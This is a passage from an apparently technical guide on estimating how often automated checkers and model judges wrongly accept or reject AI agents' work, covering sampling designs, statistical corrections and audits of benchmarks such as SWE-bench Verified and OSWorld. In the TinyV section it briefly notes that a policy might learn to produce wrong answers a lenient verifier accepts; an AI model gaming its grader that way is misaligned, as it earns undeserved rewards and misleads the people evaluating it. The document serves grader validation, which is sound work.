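Nearly all the uncertainty about the judge's FPR comes from the 432 reports that both components accept. Moving 50 labels there from the checker-only cell would narrow the margin on the judge's FPR from ±4.0 to ±3.1 points. But it would widen the margin on the judge's FNR from ±1.4 to ±3.0 points, so the best allocation depends on which rate the developer cares about more.

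*Neyman allocation*, a standard rule, gives each cell labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, estimate those standard deviations with a small pilot and set a minimum labelling probability so that no type of output goes unexamined. The gain over labelling uniformly at random may be small. In their simulation with 20,000 outputs, both methods had about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

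The developer should also fix the number of labels in advance, since checking the interval after each label and stopping when it looks good makes the interval unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs, the true value stayed inside all the intervals in only 53.5% of simulated audits. They offer a wider interval that stays valid under repeated checking.

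### When errors are rare

The experts found no sound reports among the 100 they labelled in the "neither accepts" cell. The variance formula therefore treats the whole cell as certainly unsound, but 2 of its 392 reports are sound. A random sample of 100 would miss both 55% of the time.

If the true share of sound reports in a cell is *q*, the chance of finding none in *n* random labels is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. With 100 labels it is about 3%, or about 12 of the 392 reports. (Because the experts labelled a quarter of the cell, an exact calculation lowers this to 10.)

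This matters most for the fallback, which wrongly rejects only the sound reports in this cell. Its estimated FNR is 0%, but if the cell had 12 sound reports, bringing the total number of sound reports to about 410, the FNR would be 2.9%. The developer can therefore claim only that the FNR is probably below about 3%, although its true value is 0.5%. The same 12 reports would raise the checker's estimated FNR from 4.5% to 7.3%.

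A single label can also change the estimate a lot. If the experts had found one sound report in the 100, the fallback's estimated FNR would have been 1.0% after applying the weight of 3.92, and with two it would have been 1.9%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no false negatives among the patients it verified. A single false negative would have lowered that figure to about 70%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are very few false negatives. The solution is to label more of the cell, because a formula can't correct for errors that the experts never saw.

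The same arithmetic gives the sample size for showing that an FPR is low. To show with 95% confidence that a grader's FPR is below 1%, the grader must have accepted none of 299 randomly chosen outputs that experts judged unsound. If it accepted one, the number rises to 473, and if it accepted two, to 628. Planning for the larger numbers is sensible because a grader with a true FPR of 0.5% would still accept at least one of 299 unsound outputs 78% of the time. Experts also have to label sound outputs to find the unsound ones. If 60% of outputs are unsound, finding 299 takes about 500 labels, and if the agent improves until only 20% are unsound, it takes about 1,500.

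### Several outputs for the same prompt

These sample sizes assume that the grader's errors on different outputs are independent. That is often false for outputs that a policy generated for the same prompt, because a grader that misgrades one is likely to misgrade the others. For example, a checker that can't parse fractions may reject every correct output for a problem whose answer is 3/7.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this effect with eight answers to each of 24,998 maths problems, using rule-based checkers. The *intraclass correlation* of the errors was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. This statistic, ρ, is 0 if errors are no more alike within a prompt than between prompts, and 1 if the grader is always either right about all the answers to a prompt or wrong about all of them. With *k* labelled outputs per prompt, the variance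 grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

For eight outputs and a ρ of 0.53, the design effect is 4.71, so the eight labels give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If the 299 unsound outputs in the previous calculation came in groups of eight from the same prompt, they would be equivalent to about 63 independent outputs, and the upper limit on the FPR would be nearly 5% instead of 1%. Labelling one output from each of 299 prompts would avoid this loss and take the same amount of expert time.

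A ρ of 0.53 may not apply to other graders. Xin's estimates range from about 0 for answers with units to 0.69 for answers with square roots. People also labelled only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, so the pooled figure can't be based mainly on human verdicts. Xin warns that some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is instead of how the checker handles answer formats. The distinction matters for explaining the errors, but the interval has to be wider in either case, because eight answers to one hard problem don't show how the grader handles other hard problems.

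The simplest way to get a correct interval is the *bootstrap*, which recomputes the estimate many times on samples drawn with replacement. The developer should draw whole prompts with all their labelled outputs, and likewise keep other groups together, such as tasks from one code repository. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with 10 tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

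### Correcting a judge's score with known error rates

Once the developer has a few hundred labels, the judge can grade many thousands more outputs at little cost. The share it accepts will differ from the share experts would accept, but there are ways to correct for this.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published one in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *p* is the share of outputs that the judge accepts and θ is the share that are truly sound, then p = θ(1 − FNR) + (1 − θ)FPR. Solving for θ gives

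θ = (p − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR),

where the denominator is Youden's J. In the running example the judge accepts 48% of reports, so θ is (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70, or 40%. If the agent improves and the judge accepts 76%, θ is 80%. The judge's false discovery rate on the new reports is then 0.20 × 0.20/0.76, or 5.3%, and the developer has learned this without any new labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model judges and give an interval for it. With *n* outputs graded by the judge, and m₀ unsound and m₁ sound outputs labelled by experts, the variance is approximately

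Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J².

Dividing by J² makes the estimate very uncertain when the judge is weak. Using more of the judge's verdicts can at most remove the first term, because the other two depend on the number of expert labels. Lee and colleagues also show that the correction can be worse than ignoring the judge and counting the sound outputs among the labelled ones. If the FPR and FNR are equal, the correction can beat that count only if both are below about 14.6%, which means a J above 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

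The correction assumes that the judge's FPR and FNR are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones, which may be false for a different agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using a single set of error rates for two models can even make the worse one appear better with high confidence.

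Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of judges that grade web-browsing agents. For three judges, the false negative rate was between 12% and 16% on the shortest attempts and between 52% and 82% on the longest, so an agent that takes more steps would get a lower score for equally good work. In their own partly simulated test with four agents, a single correction for all of them was up to 24.5 points off and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. When experts labelled a random sample of each agent's outputs, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

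Developers can use similar algebra to correct for experts' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recovers a judge's error rates from imperfect human labels when the humans' own error rates are known. The method assumes that, among outputs with the same true label, the human's mistakes are independent of the judge's. This is doubtful if fluent but unsupported arguments persuade both.

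### Correcting a judge's score with a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, doesn't require the judge's FPR or FNR. The developer measures how much the judge overstates quality on a random labelled sample and subtracts that from its score on the large set:

θ = p − average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict) over the labelled sample,

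with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose experts label a random 300 reports from the original agent, of which 120 are sound. The judge wrongly accepts 36 and wrongly rejects 12, so it passes 24 reports too many, or 8% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 48% − 8%, or 40%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. When the unlabelled set is very large, the variance of PPI is (w − b²)/m, where *w* is the share of wrong verdicts, *b* is the average overstatement and *m* is the number of labels. Here it is (0.16 − 0.08²)/300.

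PPI is not always better than using the labels alone. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 30%, its margin would be ±6.7 points, against ±5.5 for a simple count of the labels. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

θ = share sound in the labelled sample + λ(p − share the judge accepts in the labelled sample).

A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The developer sets λ to minimise the variance, which makes it about 0.67 in the running example. The next table shows the margins with 300 random labels and the result of applying the same labels to the improved agent. Of that agent's reports, 80% are truly sound and the judge accepts 76%.

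| Method | 95% margin, original agent | Estimate for the improved agent (truth: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±5.5 points | 40% |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.9 points | 80% |
| PPI | ±4.4 points | 68% |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 points | 59% |

PPI requires no assumption about the judge, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs the judge scores. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in simulations that changed the share of sound outputs. The Rogan–Gladen estimate in the table is correct only because the judge's error rates stayed the same. If the improved agent's remaining mistakes were subtler and the judge's FPR rose to 40%, the estimate would be 86%. Labelling a random sample of each new agent's outputs and using PPI++ is therefore safer where the budget allows.

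*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the judge's verdicts must also not depend on the labels used to correct them. If a developer rewrote the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the 300 labels, the correction would be too small, and the developer would need new labels.

PPI can also estimate a grader's errors directly, with a strong model taking the judge's place. Suppose the strong model reviews all 480 reports that the judge accepted and calls 100 of them unsound. Experts label a random 100 of the 480 and find 25 unsound, while the strong model flagged 21 of the same 100. The strong model's count is therefore low by 4 per 100 reports, and the estimated number of false positives is 100 + 480 × 0.04, or about 119, close to the true 120. Ameur and colleagues use a version that divides each expert correction by that output's probability of being selected for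 expert labeling, so it also works with stratified samples.

### Estimating error rates without any labels

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the disease. The method is a form of *latent-class analysis*, which treats the true status of each item as an unobserved variable. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method to cattle, lists its three assumptions: the two populations have different shares of diseased animals, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent given the animal's true status. For a checker (C) and a judge (J) grading batch *i*, with a share θᵢ of sound outputs, the probability that both accept is

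P(both accept) = (1 − FNR_C)(1 − FNR_J)θᵢ + FPR_C·FPR_J(1 − θᵢ).

The other three cells have similar equations. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, each batch provides three independent equations. Two batches provide six, which is enough to solve for four error rates and two shares of sound outputs.

The next example shows the effect of correlated errors, using the 1,000 original reports and 1,000 from the improved agent. The checker and judge behave the same way in both batches on sound work, and likewise on unsound work. In the second batch, both accept 714 reports, only the checker accepts 106, only the judge accepts 46 and neither accepts 134. Solving the six equations gives the following.

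| Quantity | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checker FPR | 30% | 17.1% |
| Judge FPR | 20% | 6.2% |
| Checker FNR | 5% | 5% |
| Judge FNR | 10% | 10% |
| Sound reports, original agent | 40% | 49.9% |
| Sound reports, improved agent | 80% | 83.3% |

If the errors were independent, the checker and judge would both accept 30% × 20% = 6% of the 600 unsound reports in the first batch, or 36 reports. They both accept 90. Because the equations assume independence, their solution treats the extra 54 as sound reports, which makes the agent look better and both graders look less lenient. The estimated FNRs are right only because the errors on sound reports happen to be independent in this example. The developer can't detect the problem from the data, because the wrong solution reproduces all eight counts exactly. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals but leave the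 estimates wrong.

Correlated errors are common. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different tests often work in a similar way, or all do worse on certain cases. A checker and a judge may rely on the same faulty reference answer. Adding judges may not help much, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

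Some latent-class models allow errors to depend on each other, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* recommends using one whenever such dependence is plausible. In its simulations, wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. But these models require specifying how the errors depend, and *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study for a parasitic disease, found that several models can agree and still all be wrong. It recommends obtaining true labels for some cases when the models fit poorly.

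Ameur and colleagues compared both approaches in a simulation with three judges. As the dependence between the judges grew, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while the error of an estimate that used expert labels on a random 10% of outputs stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. A few labels are also enough to show that a label-free estimate is badly off. The Hui–Walter solution in the running example implies that only about 1% of the reports both components accept are unsound, but experts who read a random 100 of those reports would find about 21 unsound ones.

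## Measuring the programmatic checker

A developer can measure a checker's error rates by having experts review a sample of its verdicts on real outputs. The developer can also run the checker on answers designed to trigger errors, which exposes faults that a random sample would often miss.

### Reviewing acceptances and rejections

In the running example, 9 of the 560 reports that the checker accepted have a wrong number or format. Suppose the experts also find that 40 of the 440 reports it rejected have the right number and format. These 40 are the 20 sound reports and 20 others with faulty analysis.

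| | Number and format right | Number or format wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 551 | 9 | 560 |
| Checker rejects | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| All reports | 591 | 409 | 1,000 |

On this narrow question, the checker's FPR is 2.2% (9/409) and its FNR is 6.8% (40/591). On whole reports, the rates are 30% and 5%. A developer who wants to improve the code should start with the 40 wrong rejections.

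Experts will usually label only a random sample of the acceptances and of the rejections. A sample of 100 rejections would contain about nine wrong ones, which is enough to reveal a pattern. A sample of 100 acceptances would contain one or two wrong ones on average, and about 17% of such samples would contain none.

### Running the checker on constructed answers

Constructed answers make rare faults in the checker easier to find. The developer takes a correct answer and writes equivalent versions that must pass and wrong versions that must fail. If the correct sales growth is 12.4%, "0.124", "12.40%" and "sales grew by 12.4 percent" must pass. "−12.4%" and "1.24%" must fail, and so must an answer that offers both 12.4% and 11.4% without choosing. An expert should confirm whether each version ought to pass, because some are debatable. Whether "12%" passes, for instance, depends on how much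 rounding the task allows.

In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin applied this method to maths answers, using 4,990 reference answers from standard datasets and 2,000 synthetic ones. Of the four configurations tested, two used math-verify, a Hugging Face library, with different settings for the kinds of expression it extracts. The third cleaned up the text of both answers and compared them. The fourth was a cascade that tried an exact text match, then a numeric comparison, then symbolic algebra.

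Gupta and Joshi report that the four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. An error rate for "math-verify" therefore means little unless the settings are reported with it. Xin fixed the parser version because the parser's behaviour varies between versions. Xin also recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections, which is sensible because a crash doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

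The same tests showed a false positive in the cascade, which accepts an off-by-one answer whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. The cascade's numeric step allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so 10,001 matches 10,000. For the question about Point72's 2,854,645 shares, it would accept any answer within 285 shares. That tolerance might be fine for a rounded estimate, but not for a count that an agent should copy exactly.

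The share of rewrites that a checker rejects is not its FNR, because the developer chose the mix of rewrites. Suppose a checker rejects one of 20 equivalent formats. It accepts 95% of the constructed answers, but if the agent uses that format for 40% of its correct answers, the FNR is 40%. Developers can use constructed tests to find faults, but they need a random sample of real outputs to estimate how much each fault adds to the FNR.

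### Sorting the disagreements

When the checker and an expert disagree, the developer needs to find out why before changing anything. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a good procedure to follow in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a benchmark of 100 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Code grades every task, with 2,228 checks in total. A language model drafts each rubric, experts revise it, a coding agent turns it into code, and experts inspect the logic.

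Experts then score agent-produced files one rubric item at a time, and the team runs the code on the same files. Comparing single items is much more informative than comparing total scores, where a wrong pass on one item can cancel a wrong fail on another. Zhou and colleagues sort disagreements into four causes, each with its own fix. The examples below illustrate these causes with a sales report.

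| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the code | The checker can't read the decimal comma in "12,4%" | Fix the code |
| Ambiguous requirement | "Recent sales" means the last quarter to the expert and the last month in the code | Rewrite the requirement |
| Valid alternative route | The agent puts the figure on a second sheet, and the code reads only the first | Extend the code to accept both |
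| Inconsistent experts | One expert accepts 12% for 12.4% and another doesn't | Agree on a rule and relabel |

Code faults and rejected alternative routes count as checker errors. Where the experts were inconsistent, the error is in the labels, so the developer should correct them and recalculate the rates. It is best to report ambiguous requirements separately, because they are specification errors and the checker may have perfectly applied the interpretation written into its code.

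Zhou and colleagues repeated the cycle until the code agreed closely enough with the experts, but they report no figure for the final agreement. Developers who copy the procedure should measure the FPR and FNR on outputs they did not use for the repairs.

Another risk comes from rewriting subjective requirements so that code can check them. Suppose a user asks for a more attractive slide, and the team turns this into rules about fonts and margins. The experts and the code will agree on whether a slide meets the rules, even if the slide is ugly. The procedure only makes the code match the rubric, so someone still has to judge whole files without the rubric.

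People completed every task in the benchmark without AI assistance, and a senior expert had to approve each submission or send it back for revision. Yet the code gave even the best human submission a score of zero on 29% of tasks, and the average was 27.8 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low average to difficult tasks and to penalties for unintended damage, and they note that the expert could not check every detail. These factors may explain most of the low scores, but a file that an expert approved and the code scored at zero is a good candidate for a false negative.

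Some of those zeros may come from how the scores combine. A file must pass every usability check, such as whether it opens and remains editable, or it scores zero. Tasks have 2.19 such checks on average. If the code wrongly failed 2% of these checks at random, about 4% of usable files would score zero. Developers should therefore test these checks most thoroughly.

### Answer checkers and the 38.5% figure

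The audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues had a small model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in reinforcement learning. They kept the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that Prime Verifier rejected. Two other language models regraded these, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct.

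They read a random 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake, so almost all of the 87,000 are probably correct. They don't describe a similar check of the other 139,000, some of which may be correct answers that one of the models misjudged. The true share of correct answers is therefore more likely to be above 38.5% than below it.

This is a false omission rate, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The FNR also depends on how many correct answers Prime Verifier accepted, which Xu and colleagues don't report, but their set-up limits that number. The model gave four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so Prime Verifier accepted at most 774,000. If all of those were correct, the FNR would be 87/(87 + 774), or about 10%. If it accepted 600,000 answers and 99% were correct, the FNR would be 87/(87 + 594), or about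 13%. An exact figure would require a count of the accepted answers and a reviewed sample of them.

An FNR slightly above 10% fits other evidence much better than 38.5%. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers on maths problems have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, which means an FNR of 7% to 14%. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so they reject around half of the correct answers.

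Xu and colleagues also sorted the wrong rejections into seven broad causes, with 31 finer ones. The next table has one example of each.

| Cause | Reference answer | Equivalent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Number format | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
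| Symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Language was the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation, although a language model did the sorting. Some of the taxonomy's examples are debatable. A teacher who asked for an exact answer would reject 85.71 for 600/7, and another example treats 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%. A developer should decide whether each example is acceptable for the task before adding it to a set of answers that must pass.

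To recover correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It runs only on rejected answers, and it sees the question and the reference along with the answer. Using it added just 6% to the training time.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on 5,000 maths questions with each grader. The clearest gain was on HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 questions, where one policy's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. However, they had chosen these questions because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each, so this gain was probably unusually large. Across four tests, the average gain was 2.6 points for one base model and 2.8 points for the other, and each model did slightly worse on one test.

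Xu and colleagues do not report an FPR for TinyV. Since TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, adding it cannot lower the combined FPR. Of the 226,000 rejected answers, 139,000 were probably wrong, so if TinyV accepted 5% of those, the policy would receive about 7,000 undeserved rewards. The training gains suggest that adding TinyV was worthwhile in these runs, but a policy might learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that TinyV accepts. Experts could easily measure TinyV's FPR by labeling a random sample of the answers it recovered and another of those it also rejected.

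### Unit tests

For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. A test can reject correct code by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Tests can also accept wrong code if they don't cover the case where the code fails.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks that ask a model to fix problems in real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these tasks and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen those 138 because models often failed them. Overly strict tests make models fail, so the sample contains a disproportionate share of flawed tasks, and the 59.4% rate can't be extended to the other 362.

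The audit found tests that reject correct solutions in 82 of the 138 tasks sampled (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have this flaw. The audit provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests, which makes those tasks less likely to be in the sample.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, in 2026 and found flaws in about 30% of its 731 tasks. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, the 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, so the two figures don't show that SWE-bench Pro has better tests. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is unknown but above 16.4%.

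These figures count tasks rather than solutions, so none of them is an FNR. Flawed tests might reject every correct solution to one task but only a few unusual ones to another. To estimate the FNR, the developer would collect solutions from the agents, have software engineers judge a random sample without seeing the test results, and calculate the share of correct solutions that failed the tests.

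### State checks for computer-use agents

When an agent operates a web browser or a desktop, a program often grades it by inspecting the final answer, the web address or the state of the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 attempts using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, without seeing the other's labels. Two groups of people then independently labelled the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and a random 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups gave the same label, it was final, and otherwise a majority vote decided it. For the other 46 attempts, the final label is the one both models gave.

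| Final label | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent succeeded and the checker was wrong | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
| The evidence could not settle it | 5 | 3.3% |

Of the rejections reviewed, 10.7% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 6.7% to 16.6%. This is a false omission rate, like Xu and colleagues' 38.5%. Dong and colleagues reviewed no recorded successes, so the audit gives neither an FNR nor an FPR. The 10.7% also averages over fixed quotas of 57 attempts from one benchmark and 23 or 24 from each of the others, so a different mix of benchmarks would give a different figure.

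The error rate varied with the type of check. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, 5 of 23 recorded failures were wrong. In one of them, the checker rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 8 of 57 recorded failures were wrong, mostly because the agent had reached the goal in a way the check did not cover. On WorkArena, where the checker inspects particular records in business software, none of the 24 recorded failures were wrong, but a true error rate of up to about 12% could easily produce no errors in such a small sample.

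No change to the checker could have fixed the seven broken tasks, so it makes sense to exclude them from its error rate and report them separately. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Five tasks in AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, ran into problems such as dead search engines and tests designed to block bots.

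The labels are uncertain. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 attempts they reviewed, many of which were in the sample because they were hard to label. The share of those attempts with a wrong verdict or a broken task ranged from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. People never reviewed the other 46 of the 150 labels. A developer who copies this design should report how often people overturned the models on the 30 reviewed attempts where the models agreed, because that is the best estimate of the error rate in the 46 unreviewed labels.

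When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the evidence shown to reviewers, GPT-5.5 found 8 of the checker's wrong rejections instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An expert who reads only the agent's text log will therefore tend to confirm the checker's mistakes.

### A rule-based checker with known errors

The audits so far reviewed mostly rejections. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) uses deliberately inserted errors to test how much bad work a checker accepts. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 altered copies, each with one changed figure. Most of the changes were between 0.5% and 20%. A program then tested 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

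The program flagged none of the 43 unaltered statements and found 52.8% of the injected errors. Panda, like *PROBE*, counts a flagged problem as a "positive", and so reports a false positive rate of 0% and a recall of 52.8%. For a grader, where a "positive" is a pass, the same results are an FNR of 0% and an FPR of 47.2%.

The program's detection rate depended mainly on which figure Panda had changed. It found all 738 mismatches between statements, such as two different figures for net income, because its rules compare those figures directly. It found only 31% of the errors within a statement's sums and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. The size of the change hardly mattered at the strictest tolerance. Loosening the tolerance to 1% raised the share of missed errors from 47.2% to 61.4%, and loosening it to 5% raised the share to 78.5%.

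The 0% false-alarm rate may not hold for real filings, where rounding or unusual line items could trigger false alarms. Panda built the unaltered statements so that all 15 relationships held exactly, and filled in some missing totals from the others, which made false alarms impossible. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, the program found every injected error but also flagged every unaltered statement, so Youden's J fell from 0.53 to 0. For example, one added rule required spending on equipment to equal all the cash used for investing, which is false for a company that also buys other businesses.

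Panda also found that in 119 of the altered statements, the changed figure was missing from the version shown to the language models. Nobody could detect such an error from the statement alone, so Panda excluded these cases when comparing the models. Developers who write their own bad variants should have an expert confirm that each one is visibly wrong.

### Why checkers err in different directions

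Many answer checkers are strict, and their errors are mostly false negatives, but Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type.

A checker that compares an output with one expected form tends to reject good work, because correct answers usually have more forms than the checker's author listed. This explains most of the wrong rejections by Prime Verifier, WebArena and OSWorld. A checker that tests only some of the properties of good work tends to accept bad work, because an output can have those properties and still be wrong. The program with 15 accounting rules accepts bad work for this reason, as does the checker in the running example, which doesn't check the method.

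A single checker, such as Xin's cascade, can both reject a correct answer because of its notation and accept a wrong one because the checker's tolerance is too wide. Panda's 30 relationships show that each added rule catches more bad work but also rejects good work wherever the assumption behind it fails.

A checker's errors depend partly on who wrote it, because people write checks for the solutions and mistakes they can imagine. Someone who has just written a reference solution may test for its incidental details, while someone who worries about rejecting good work may set a loose tolerance. An author who also chooses the test cases may overlook the same things in both. It helps to have someone else construct the answers that must pass and fail, and to keep adding cases from real outputs, which often use approaches that neither person thought of.

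## Measuring the model judge

Measuring a judge takes more repetition than measuring a checker. A developer can usually find the cause of a checker's mistake by reading the code, but a judge's verdict depends on the model, the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and it can change between two identical requests.

### Fixing the judge and scoring each criterion

The developer first fixes the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the criteria and the material that the judge sees. A change to any of these creates a judge with unknown error rates. The judge then grades the same pairs of output and criterion as the experts, and the developer counts the false positives and false negatives on each criterion.

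Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested four judges this way in *Rubricon*, their paper on a method for generating rubrics automatically. They used over 3,400 pairs from ProfBench, a benchmark in which experts label whether responses to professional questions meet specific criteria. They ran each judge with ProfBench's original prompt and with a prompt they wrote, which contains one response and one criterion and asks for YES or NO. The table gives Cohen's κ between each judge and the experts.

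| Judge | New prompt | ProfBench's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.533 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.580 | 0.582 |

GPT-5 mini ranks first of the four with one prompt and third with the other, so its κ is hard to interpret unless the prompt is reported too. The differences are small, though, and each κ would have a margin of about ±0.03 even if all 3,400 pairs were independent.

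Like alpha, κ doesn't show which way a judge errs, so the developer should report the FPR and FNR separately. If the experts pass half the criteria, κ equals Youden's J. A κ of 0.581 then means the two rates add up to about 42%, but it doesn't show how large each one is.

Judges can differ a lot in strictness. Tkachenko and colleagues had three judges grade the same medical answers from a trained policy against criteria written by physicians. The average score was 0.74 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 from GPT-5 mini and 0.57 from Claude Sonnet 5. All three still scored this policy about 3 points higher than a second one. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing two policies even if its absolute scores are far off, as long as its errors affect both equally.

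### Error rates by difficulty and type of criterion

In the running example, the judge accepts 120 of the 600 unsound reports, for an FPR of 20%. Suppose the experts also sort these reports by how hard the fault is to see. The judge accepts 20 of the 400 reports with an obvious fault (5%) and 100 of the 200 with a subtle fault (50%). If the agent improves until only subtle faults remain, the judge's FPR will rise to 50% even though the judge hasn't changed.

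The experts should also report how often they agree with one another on the hard items. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity norms, two judges agreed on 96.3% of responses overall but on only 92.4% when the prompt had a "covert" framing. Three human annotators also agreed least on the covert prompts, so some of the judges' disagreement there probably comes from ambiguous cases.

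Judges tend to do better on specific criteria than on general impressions. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that the judge agreed with humans most on clearly structured criteria and least on presentation and form. The judge's scores for whether the result was correct also correlated more closely with the human's on solutions written by people (0.76) than on solutions written by models (0.62). A developer who plans to use the judge on model outputs should therefore validate it on model outputs.

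Scales with several levels need particular care. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares judges with the combined labels of five experts. The judge matched the experts exactly on 92% of validity checks but on only 66.7% of scores on a five-level scale. κ for the five-level scores was still 0.84, because the version used gives partial credit for near misses. If a developer turns such a score into a pass or fail, a near miss that crosses the pass mark becomes a false positive or a false negative.

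Breaking down the results can also reveal errors in the labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), annotators gave the top level to an answer that claimed LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. In most LED televisions, the diodes only backlight a liquid-crystal panel. Three judges gave the answer a lower level because of this false claim, as the wording of the top level required. A simple count would record three false negatives, even though the label was wrong.

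### Separating instability from bias

Some of a judge's errors are random, so they appear in one run but not the next. The developer can reduce these by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Other errors are systematic. The judge gives the same wrong verdict on an item every time, so more runs don't help.

Over eight runs, GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of the ProfBench criteria (κ = 0.943), but its κ with the experts was only 0.581. Tkachenko and colleagues also report that it matched the experts on 72.5% of a subset of 367 criteria, leaving 27.5% disagreement. If the judge was as stable on this subset as on the whole set, nearly all of that disagreement would be systematic, and a majority vote over any number of runs could remove at most 2.8 of the 27.5 points, because voting only affects verdicts that vary between runs.

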